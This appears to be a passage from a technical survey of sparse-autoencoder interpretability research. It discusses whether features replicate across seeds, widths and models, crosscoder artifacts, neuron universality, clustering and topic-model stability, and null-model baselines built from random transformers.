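Leask and colleagues added features from a wider SAE to a narrower one. Features whose best match in the narrower SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce its error, and they call these *novel* features. Features with closer matches tended to increase the error, and they call these *reconstruction* features. Of the 1,536 features in their second-narrowest SAE, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the narrowest, which has 768 features. Adding all 657 to the narrowest SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. The 1,536-feature SAE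 had an error 18% lower than the narrowest, so the novel features accounted for roughly half of that difference.

One of the novel features was active on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the narrow SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The narrow SAE's error was 0.59 higher when this feature was active than when it was inactive, while the wide SAE's error was 0.29 higher. Chance differences between runs can't explain most of the novel features, because 94% of features had a match when the two SAEs were the same width.

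The other 879 features in the wide SAE outnumber all 768 in the narrow one, so some must share a nearest neighbour. Leask and colleagues linked similar features into groups and swapped each group in the narrow SAE for its counterpart in the wide one. The swaps reduced the number of active features on average. Their effect on the error is less clear because the main text reports an average improvement, while a caption in the appendix says they generally make the error worse.

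On Gemma 2 2B, a similarity of about 0.4 separated the two groups. Features between 0.4 and 0.7 mostly repeated information that the narrower SAE already had, even though they fell below the usual threshold for a match. A feature without a match can therefore be a poor copy of something the other dictionary contains.

### Features made from other features

Some reconstruction features resembled several features in the narrow SAE, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A wider SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. The nine features contain no new information, but they make the code sparser, and training rewards sparsity.

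To look for such combinations, they trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 features and rebuilt the 49,152 directions of a wide GPT-2 SAE, using about four features for each. The direction of an Albert Einstein feature broke down into features for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 features, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a feature's parts and picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

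The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each direction in the meta-SAE with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that many features in wide dictionaries are combinations of features found in narrow ones.

The decomposition is weaker evidence that the parts are basic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein feature may contain something that its listed parts don't. The meta-SAE also has to use few features at a time, which could lead it to learn compounds too.

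Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical dictionary, because narrow dictionaries are incomplete and wide ones contain features that can be broken down further. They recommend choosing the width to suit the task. When they used a single SAE feature to predict properties such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review, the effect of width varied between datasets. They studied only two language models and no very wide SAEs, and they remain uncertain whether a canonical set of features exists. Their results suggest that making SAEs wider would not be enough to find one.

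### Wider dictionaries agree less with each other

Paulo and Belrose found that on Pythia-160M, the wider the SAEs, the smaller the fraction of features shared by two SAEs trained from different seeds. If SAEs approached a fixed set of true features as they grew, this fraction would rise. They write that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". Their lower figure for Llama 3 8B fits this trend, but that comparison changes the model as well as the width.

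Undertraining may account for part of the fall. The SAEs in this comparison were all trained on the same 8 billion tokens. If a wider dictionary has more rare features, there are fewer training examples for each of them. Since longer training raised the overlap between seeds, a fairer test would train wider SAEs for longer.

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause, because absorption gets worse with longer training while agreement between seeds improves. They also found no absorption in their SAEs, although the available test was designed mainly for a different part of the model.

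### Does a given feature have a counterpart in another model?

*Towards Universality*, mentioned earlier, looked for counterparts to individual features across Pythia-160M, a transformer, and a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba processes text through a running internal state instead of a transformer's attention mechanism. Both models were trained on the same text and split it into the same tokens, so features can be matched by their activity on each token. The researchers trained SAEs with 24,576 features after every layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature, they then found the highest correlation with any Mamba feature.

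To see how much of the disagreement came from the architecture, they made two easier comparisons:

| What differs from the original Pythia SAEs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAE training only | 0.81 |
| SAE training and the seed of the Pythia model | 0.76 |
| SAE training and the architecture (Mamba) | 0.74 |

The average is well below 1 even when both sets of SAEs describe the same model. Changing the model's seed lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. This is encouraging for universality, since most of the drop below 1 comes from training new SAEs. The comparison with Mamba has a small advantage, though, because a match can come from any of Mamba's 24 layers, while Pythia has only 12.

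Matches also tended to occur at the same relative depth, so a feature a third of the way through Pythia usually had its closest counterpart about a third of the way through Mamba. We would not expect accidental matches to line up this way.

The study's other baseline, the correlation between individual neurons in the two models, is less useful. It was almost zero, so SAE features match better than neurons do. But neurons are active much more often than SAE features, so this baseline doesn't show the best correlation that unrelated *sparse* features would reach by chance.

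The average of 0.74 also covers very different features. More than 30% of Pythia features had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95, but pairs with correlations close to 1 were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. Two models given the same tokens could easily both have such features. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The researchers suggest that two of these features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. Whether they count as the same feature depends on how they will be used.

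### Do whole feature spaces have the same shape?

Two models could arrange their features in similar ways even if many individual features had no exact counterpart. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested this by first pairing each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. They then removed pairs that responded to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs that shared none of their five top tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. Typically, about 20% of the pairs remained.

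For these pairs, Lan and colleagues compared the decoder directions with two measures that ignore rotation, since two models don't share a coordinate system. One is *representational similarity analysis* (RSA). It calculates the distance between every two features within a model,

$$D_{ij} = \|\mathbf{d}_i-\mathbf{d}_j\|_2,$$

and then checks whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. The second is *singular vector canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA). If $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ hold the paired directions, one pair per row, SVCCA discards the directions of least variation and looks for weights $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ that maximize

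$$\operatorname{corr}(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{a},\,\mathbf{Y}\mathbf{b}).$$

The score is the average of the highest correlations found this way.

The SVCCA score between features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the same features were paired at random. RSA, which compares the distances between features, was only 0.195, though random pairings scored almost zero. The distances therefore matched much less closely than the SVCCA score suggests. Layers near the middle of the models generally scored highest.

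Groups of related features gave similar results. For 24 features linked to emotion words in two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83, and it fell to 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs within the group. The evidence was weaker for 21 features linked to countries in two Gemma models, where SVCCA was 0.39 against 0.17 for shuffled pairs, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.07).

These scores are weak evidence of whether a given feature has a counterpart in the other model. Suppose one model's "Monday" feature were paired with the other's "Tuesday" feature, and "sad" with "lonely". The pairs would be wrong, but days would still lie near days and emotions near emotions, so SVCCA could be far above its random baseline. Conversely, Lan and colleagues report that pairs with an average activity correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of about 0.03.

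The filtering limits the claim further, because the 0.70 describes only the features that survived a search for shared tokens, and most didn't. Lan and colleagues claim that models share weakly universal features and relations between them, but they acknowledge that SAEs don't capture these consistently.

In the same paper, two Pythia-70M SAEs that differed only in their seed had an average SVCCA of 0.376 at matching layers, lower than the score between the two Gemma models. These two SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, about 1% of the data used for the public Pythia SAEs, so the low score probably reflects poor training. But it also shows that the result depends heavily on which SAEs are compared.

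Another control compared SAEs from the trained Pythia-70M with SAEs from a copy with random weights. Similarity was very low, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. This suggests that the method detects something models learn. However, these SAEs were trained only briefly, so the appropriate baseline for the 1% is the 2–4% of pairs that survived in other comparisons of briefly trained SAEs, not the usual 20%.

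### How crosscoders can invent differences between models

Instead of matching two dictionaries afterwards, researchers can train one dictionary on both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders partly for this purpose. To compare an original language model with a version fine-tuned for chat, a crosscoder reads both models' activations and produces a single sparse code. Each feature *j* has one activation, $z_j$, but two decoder directions:

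$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{orig}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{orig}}+\sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}^{\text{orig}}_j,\qquad
\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}+\sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}_j.$$

A feature seems to exist only in the chat model if its direction in the original model has a length near zero. Lindsey and colleagues found three clear groups of features in a million-feature crosscoder for Claude 3 Sonnet. One group was shared by both versions of the model, and each version also had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features. Most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues likewise report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features tend to be active more often than shared ones and to mix several meanings.

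Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced many of the exclusive features to the training objective. It includes the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_j z_j\left(\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{orig}}_j\|+\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}_j\|\right),$$

which can make a shared concept look exclusive in two ways.

In the first, *complete shrinkage*, the penalty shrinks the weaker of the two directions to zero. In a simplified case with $z_j=1$, suppose a model contains the concept with strength $c$ and the decoder direction has length $b$. The loss is $(c-b)^2+\lambda b$, which is minimized at $b=c-\lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=1$, a strength of 2 in the chat model gives a direction of length 1.5, while a strength of 0.4 in the original model gives a length of zero. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although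 the original model has the concept at a fifth of the strength.

In the second, *latent decoupling*, other features represent the concept in the original model. For example, one shared feature could become a chat-only feature and an original-only feature that are active on the same inputs. The reconstruction stays the same, and so does the penalty, because it adds the two lengths. Training therefore does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

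Researchers trained a crosscoder with the standard penalty on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and it labeled 3,176 features as chat-only. To test these labels, they measured how well each feature could explain the original model's activations when rescaled, and found that most were not specific to the chat model. They also trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active features instead of penalizing their lengths. Splitting a shared feature in two then uses up more of that limit, and most of its chat-only features were genuine.

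An intervention supported the diagnosis. Minder and colleagues added features to the original model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how closely the resulting predictions matched the chat model's own. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features that looked most exclusive closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, while the other half closed 6%. With the standard penalty, the features that looked most exclusive did no better than the others.

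Crosscoders can also compare more than two versions of a model. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies them to snapshots from a language model's training to follow how features emerge. In such a study, a penalty that shrinks weak directions to zero could make a feature seem to appear later than it did.

### Would explanation scores have revealed any of this?

Scoring one dictionary at a time would not reveal feature splitting. The broad base64 feature and its three narrower replacements can all have accurate descriptions, so both dictionaries could score well. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes the same point about SAE evaluations more generally.

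A detection test would probably miss absorption too, for the same reason it misses other overly broad descriptions. If one passage in 1,000 contains "lion", a random sample of 100 silent passages has about a 90% chance of containing none.

Rating whether a feature's top passages share a meaning could flag features with almost no counterpart in another model. In *Towards Universality*, GPT-4o judged whether the ten passages that most activated each Pythia feature had a consistent meaning. For most features that failed, the highest correlation with any feature in the other model was below about 0.2. Such ratings would help much less in distinguishing a correlation of 0.4 from one of 0.95, because features at both levels can have a clear theme.

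For crosscoders, Minder and colleagues found that the chat-only features most affected by shrinkage and decoupling had significantly lower detection scores. Discarding low-scoring features would have removed some of those wrongly labelled chat-only. But a detection score depends only on the activation $z_j$, which is the same for both models, while a feature is classed as exclusive to one model based on the lengths of its decoder directions. If the penalty shrank one of those directions to zero and left the activation unchanged, the score would not change.

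## Does the same gap appear for neurons and clusters?

Neurons and clusters can also have good descriptions without replicating, and researchers had evidence of this long before SAEs. Researchers can test whether an SAE feature replicates by retraining the SAE on the same model. Neurons are part of the model itself, so testing whether one replicates requires training the whole model again.

### Are neurons easier to describe than random directions?

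People have long interpreted neurons by looking at the inputs that activate them most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether neurons deserve this special attention. They used image classifiers trained on handwritten digits and on photographs, and searched for the images that maximize

$$\langle \phi(x), \mathbf{v}\rangle,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a layer's activation vector for image $x$. If $\mathbf{v}$ points along one neuron's axis, the search finds that neuron's top images. They also tried random directions, which mix all the neurons in the layer. The top images for these seemed to have just as much in common. They concluded that meaning belongs to the space as a whole rather than to individual neurons, but their evidence was a few rows of images judged by eye.

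Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgment with a score. They collected images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel, and treated the strongest 0.5% of a neuron's activations as an attempt to outline a concept. If $M$ is the region where the neuron is strongly active and $L$ is the region with the label, the score is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum|M\cap L|}{\sum|M\cup L|},$$

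summed over the images. A neuron counted as a detector for its best concept if the score was above 0.04. When they randomly rotated a layer of 256 neurons, which replaced every neuron with a mixture, the number of different concepts detected fell by 80%. The rotated layer held exactly the same information, so the neurons in this network really were easier to label than random directions.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A direction's few top images can share a theme even if the direction doesn't track any concept across the rest of the data, and only the second method would detect this mismatch.

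Bau and colleagues also retrained their network three times from new random weights and found about the same number of detectors each time. They compared totals rather than individual neurons, so the result shows that the overall level of interpretability replicates, but the detectors themselves could have differed between runs.

### How many neurons return in a retrained model?

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) had already compared individual neurons in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights and reached nearly the same accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%). For each neuron in one network, they found the neuron in the same layer of another whose activity correlated with it most. These highest correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so some neurons had almost perfect counterparts and others had no close counterpart. They suggest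 that one network might use six neurons to represent variation among faces while another uses five, which would leave one of the six without a counterpart even though both networks represent the same thing.

For language models, the most detailed comparison comes from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They ran 100 million tokens through GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. For each neuron $i$ in one model, they calculated an *excess correlation*,

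$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}\Big),$$

where $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ in another model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the same quantity after a random rotation of that model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

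Universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular letter, one was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text. Universal neurons were also inactive most of the time but occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that respond to one thing. This is good evidence that neurons that replicate tend to be easy to describe. We can conclude little about whether easily described neurons tend to replicate, because Gurnee and colleagues looked for interpretations only among neurons that had passed the universality threshold. Many other neurons could have good descriptions too.

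Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed such neurons through training in GPT-2 small. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters, and over 80% of universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The threshold had a larger effect than training time. At the last checkpoint, the share was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6. They also report that switching off all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others, about 94% of the neurons, changed them very little. That result is surprising enough to need an independent check.

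A retrained model may also behave differently. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions grew more alike early in training and then diverged. Larger models later converged again, but smaller ones did not. A neuron might therefore be missing from a retrained model because that model works differently. This can't explain why an SAE feature disappears under a new seed, since both SAEs are trained on the same model, so the neuron figures of 1% to 6% are not directly comparable with the SAE figures given earlier.

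### A neuron with several apparent meanings

Even without retraining, a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the text used to study it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the 768 numbers that the language model BERT produces for a whole sentence, calling each one a neuron. The sentences from the question site Quora that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events, and in novels they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

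To find out how common such patterns were, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its embedding space. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ones furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along the same direction differ from one dataset to the next.

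Few of GPT-2's neurons are universal, so if recognizable patterns are nearly as common among its neurons, most neurons with such a pattern do not return in a retrained model. But seeing a pattern in ten sentences is a much easier test than a modern explanation score. Explanations still depend on the dataset under stricter tests. For example, the same SAE feature was described as bacterial infection in one corpus and computer viruses in another.

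### Why a compact group nearly always gets a good label

Clustering algorithms group items that lie close together, usually in a space where nearby items are similar. The items in any compact group in such a space will have something in common that a language model can describe. The description can fit well no matter where the algorithm places the group's boundary.

A simple case is a large set of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no clusters. The standard algorithm *k-means* places $k$ centres to minimize the average squared distance between each point and its nearest centre. With four centres, it cuts the range into quarters, and the label "numbers from 0.25 to 0.5" predicts membership of the second group perfectly. With five centres, the labels are just as accurate, but none of the original four groups remains.

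### Topic models with high coherence and low stability

Topic models provide real examples, because researchers have separately measured the quality of their groups and the agreement between runs. A topic model represents each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. People usually interpret a topic by its most probable words, such as "storm", "tropical", "hurricane" and "winds".

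The usual automatic measure of a topic's quality is its *coherence*, which is high if its top words tend to occur near one another in a reference collection of text. For each pair of words, the most common version calculates

$$\text{NPMI}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\log\frac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)}.$$

This is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they always occur together. If each word appears in 1% of text windows and both appear in 0.5%, it is about 0.74. Like an explanation score, coherence uses units from only one run.

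Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, compared a neural topic model, D-VAE, with a classical one from the software package MALLET. On Wikipedia articles with 50 topics, D-VAE had an average coherence of 0.256, against 0.156 for MALLET. But neither human ratings nor a test in which people spotted an intruding word confirmed that the neural topics were better.

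The ranking reversed when the same group measured stability. In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) trained each model ten times, matched topics one to one between runs, and measured the distance between their ranked word lists, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). With 50 topics and a vocabulary of 15,000 words, the average distance on Wikipedia articles was 0.32 for MALLET and 0.63 for D-VAE. On summaries of US congressional bills, it was 0.33 for MALLET and 0.81 for D-VAE. MALLET's weather topic kept nearly the same top words in all ten runs, while D-VAE's changed from "hurricane" and "winds" to specialist terms such as "extratropical" and "dvorak".

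These runs differed in both training settings and random seed, which makes this a harder test than changing the seed alone. When only the seed changed, the neural models improved, but MALLET was still more stable in most comparisons. None of the 35 papers on new neural topic models that Hoyle and colleagues reviewed had compared stability, so few people would have noticed the problem from the literature.

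Newer tools that cluster whole documents also vary between runs. *TriTopic* (2026), which proposes an alternative to them, reports that standard implementations often reach an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72. This index measures how much two clusterings agree on which documents belong together, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### A stable clustering can have the wrong number of clusters

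Many people choose the number of clusters by looking for the number that gives the most stable result. In 2006, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, proved that this can fail even with unlimited data. They measured instability as the expected distance between the clusterings that an algorithm $A$ produces from two independent samples,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(A(S_1),A(S_2)\big)\big].$$

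Here $d$ is the chance that two random points share a cluster in one clustering but not in the other. Suppose the algorithm minimizes an objective function, as k-means does, and the full data distribution has a single best clustering. With enough data, every run comes close to that clustering, so the runs are close to one another. The theorem does not require the best clustering to have a sensible number of groups.

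One of their examples has points spread evenly over two separate intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. There are clearly two clusters, but suppose we ask k-means for three. It has to split one of the intervals. If a share $w$ of the points lies in the upper interval, the average squared distance is

$$\tfrac{4}{3}-w \;\text{ if it splits the upper interval, and }\; \tfrac{1}{3}+w \;\text{ if it splits the lower one.}$$

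When $w$ is one half, the two splits have the same k-means objective, and different samples produce different splits. When $w$ is 0.51, the objective values are about 0.823 and 0.843, and with enough data k-means always splits the upper interval. The result is then stable, but three is still the wrong number of clusters. The evenly spread numbers between 0 and 1 are a more extreme case, because k-means is stable on them for every $k$.

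Real algorithms can also get stuck in suboptimal solutions, which adds instability that the theorem leaves out. In a later overview, *Clustering stability*, von Luxburg (2010) agrees that completely unstable solutions should be rejected, but finds it much less clear that the most stable one is the right choice.

A similar problem appears with simulated topics. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, generated 50 collections of documents from ten known topics and fitted a classical topic model to each collection 50 times. The fitted topics were generally more similar to those from other runs than to the true topics. The main exception was data in which the true topics shared no words, where the model found the right top words but not the right probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Coherence peaked at ten topics for those data, but it generally peaked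 at fewer than ten when the true topics overlapped, because broad topics that merge several true ones can still contain closely related words.

### Fifteen kinds of reasoning step

A small set of categories can score well and replicate. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They averaged each model's activations over each sentence of this reasoning and trained very small TopK SAEs on these averages, treating each feature as a category of reasoning step. A language model named and described the categories from example sentences, and the researchers scored how well a judge could use the names and descriptions to classify other sentences. For the model ORZ-7B, 14 of the 15 category names matched names written by people.

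They tested replication separately by training the 15-feature SAE for ORZ-7B with five seeds. Across the ten pairs of runs, an average of 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) had a one-to-one match with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The average similarity was 0.886. Fifteen random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost never come close to this.

Venhoff and colleagues contrast their result with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for a large SAE. Paulo and Belrose's stricter matching rule may explain some of the difference, but dictionary size probably accounts for most of it. An SAE with only 15 features has to use them for the patterns that explain the most variation in the data. Each feature is trained on many examples, and leaving out a major pattern would make reconstruction much worse. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, many entries cover rare details. Swapping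 one of these for another barely changes the training loss, so training with different seeds can produce different features.

Von Luxburg points out that clusterings with fewer groups also tend to agree better between samples, even when the data has no clusters. Suppose k-means divides numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each boundary moves by 0.005 from one sample to the next. With two groups, 0.5% of the numbers change group, but with 20 groups there are 19 boundaries, so 9.5% change. One remedy is to divide this instability by its value in comparable data without clusters.

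Retraining a whole model can also change details while preserving large-scale structure. *Embryology of a Language Model (2025)* maps how groups of tokens develop in four language models trained from different seeds. The overall arrangement was very similar in all four, but one group, the "spacing fin", ejected tokens from the main body during training in only two.

The 93.3% is therefore good evidence that the categories for ORZ-7B don't depend on a lucky seed, but not that the model has exactly 15 kinds of reasoning step. Venhoff and colleagues set the size of each dictionary at the point where the judged scores stopped improving much, which gave 5 to 15 categories depending on the model.

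They also tested whether the categories were useful for changing a model's behaviour. For each category, they trained a vector to produce that kind of reasoning in the model as it was before reasoning training. Adding these vectors at the right moments recovered about 76% of the performance gap when the reasoning model had learned by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, even though the categories had received similar scores in both cases.

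## Can explanations score well when nothing has been learned?

A high explanation score is good evidence that a network has learned something only if a network that had learned nothing would score lower. But in several experiments, SAEs trained on language models with random weights produced features whose descriptions scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models.

### The logic of a null model

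To run such a test, researchers build a *null model*, which lacks the structure they hope to detect, and score it the same way as the trained model. It serves as a comparison, like a placebo in a drug trial. Suppose, with invented rates, that 70% of the trained model's features score above some threshold. If 20% of the null model's features do too, a high score is 3.5 times as likely with the structure as without it. If 65% do, the ratio is only 1.08, and a high score is almost no evidence of the structure.

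Random guessing is a weaker baseline than a null model. A detection score of 0.85 is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but features from a null model might also score 0.85.

Null models test different things depending on what they leave out. Randomizing the language model's weights removes everything the model learned but keeps the text, the architecture and the SAE's training. Researchers can instead keep the trained language model and fix part of the SAE at random values, which removes some of what the SAE would have learned.

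### SAEs on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and judged them by fuzzing. They compared each trained model with three random versions of it:

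- one in which Gaussian noise replaced every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix;
- one that was randomized in the same way but kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter and leave the model;
- the model as it was before its first training step.

A noise control kept the trained weights but gave each token a fresh random vector every time it appeared, so "dog" never had the same vector twice. The activations then had no connection to the words in the text, and no description of those words could predict them.

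The noise control scored close to chance, as expected. On Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained model and the three random versions overlapped. The random versions did worse than the trained ones on the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. The pattern was similar for detection scores and, in two of the models, for SAEs trained on ten times as much text.

The random models' features were often easy to describe because they responded to a single word. In a random Pythia-6.9B that kept its embeddings, one feature activated on "small" in all of its top passages, and another on "tasks". Descriptions of such features can be true, and Heap and colleagues accept that a random network still performs a simple computation, which an SAE might describe faithfully. But the word "small" is already in the input text, so a feature that detects it is not evidence of anything the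 model learned.

### A measure that did separate them

Heap and colleagues expected trained models to have more abstract features, so they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If $q(v)$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $v$ in its top passages, the feature's *token entropy* is

$$H = -\sum_v q(v)\log q(v).$$

This is 0 for a feature that is active on only one token and ln 8, or about 2.1, for a feature whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens.

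In trained models, average entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as we would expect if later features respond to ideas that many different words can express. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not show the same rise. But the noise control had high entropy in every layer because its features were active on arbitrary tokens, so high entropy alone does not show that a model has learned anything.

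Entropy and explanation scores are more useful together. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, features that were active on a wider variety of tokens tended to score worse. The trained model also had features that were active on many tokens and still scored well, as an abstract feature with a good description should. An average score doesn't distinguish these features from single-word features. Heap and colleagues present entropy as a preliminary measure, since a feature can respond to many tokens without being abstract.

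### Why a random network has features that people can describe

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations, and leave open which matters more. The first is that text is already sparse, and a random network preserves this. Any particular word or topic is absent from most passages. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few active directions plus some noise, $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

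$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{W}\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

Multiplying by $\mathbf{W}$ changes the directions from $\mathbf{D}$ to $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D}$ but leaves the sparse code $\mathbf{z}$ the same, so an SAE can still search for it. This calculation leaves out the nonlinear steps in real networks, but in a small simulation with a nonlinear network, the sparse structure survived those steps too.

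The other explanation is that random networks create sparse structure. To test this, Heap and colleagues made synthetic data from 512 ground-truth features, with about five active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise. SAEs could reconstruct the synthetic data much more sparsely than the noise. Passing both through a random two-layer network removed most of that difference, which suggests that the network's output is fairly sparse whatever the input.

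The noise control helps decide between the two explanations, at least for descriptions. A network may well create sparse structure from noise, but that structure is unrelated to the text, so no description of the text can predict it. Whatever made the random models' features describable must have come from the text.

In an earlier experiment by Bricken and colleagues, however, explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. They made the random model by shuffling the entries of each of the trained model's weight matrices, then trained an SAE on it. They found many single-token features but couldn't make sense of the rest. The two results are partly compatible, because Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random models when the models were small. Bricken and colleagues also scored their explanations by simulation, which is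 a harder test than fuzzing.

The gap may narrow because the SAE dictionaries grew, rather than because the models did. Heap and colleagues gave every SAE 64 times as many features as its activation vectors had dimensions, so dictionary size rose with model size, from about 33,000 features to about 262,000. A larger dictionary has more room for single-word features, which are the easiest to describe.

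The type of data probably matters too. Heap and colleagues cite work on models trained on chess games, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way a particular word is rare in text. Their own experiments cover only Pythia models, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

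### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- a *frozen decoder*, whose directions stay at their random starting values;
- a *soft-frozen decoder*, whose directions can move, but only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their random start;
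- a *frozen encoder*, whose weights stay random, so that training can change only the threshold at which each feature becomes active and the direction it adds.

To score explanations, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each SAE and judged each description on 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that don't. *Probing* picks the single feature that best predicts a property, such as the sentiment of a review, and measures its accuracy. Guessing would score 0.5. *Causal editing* replaces some feature values for one subject with those of another. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people in Paris speak French. The score averages the edit's success at changing the chosen fact and its success at leaving other facts unchanged.

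The paper's main claim is that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline produced all three scores. The soft-frozen decoder produced the editing score, and its average explanation score was 0.88 in the detailed results. The strictly frozen decoder produced the probing score, while the soft-frozen decoder scored only 0.66 on probing.

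| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

*BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, from Korznikov and colleagues.*

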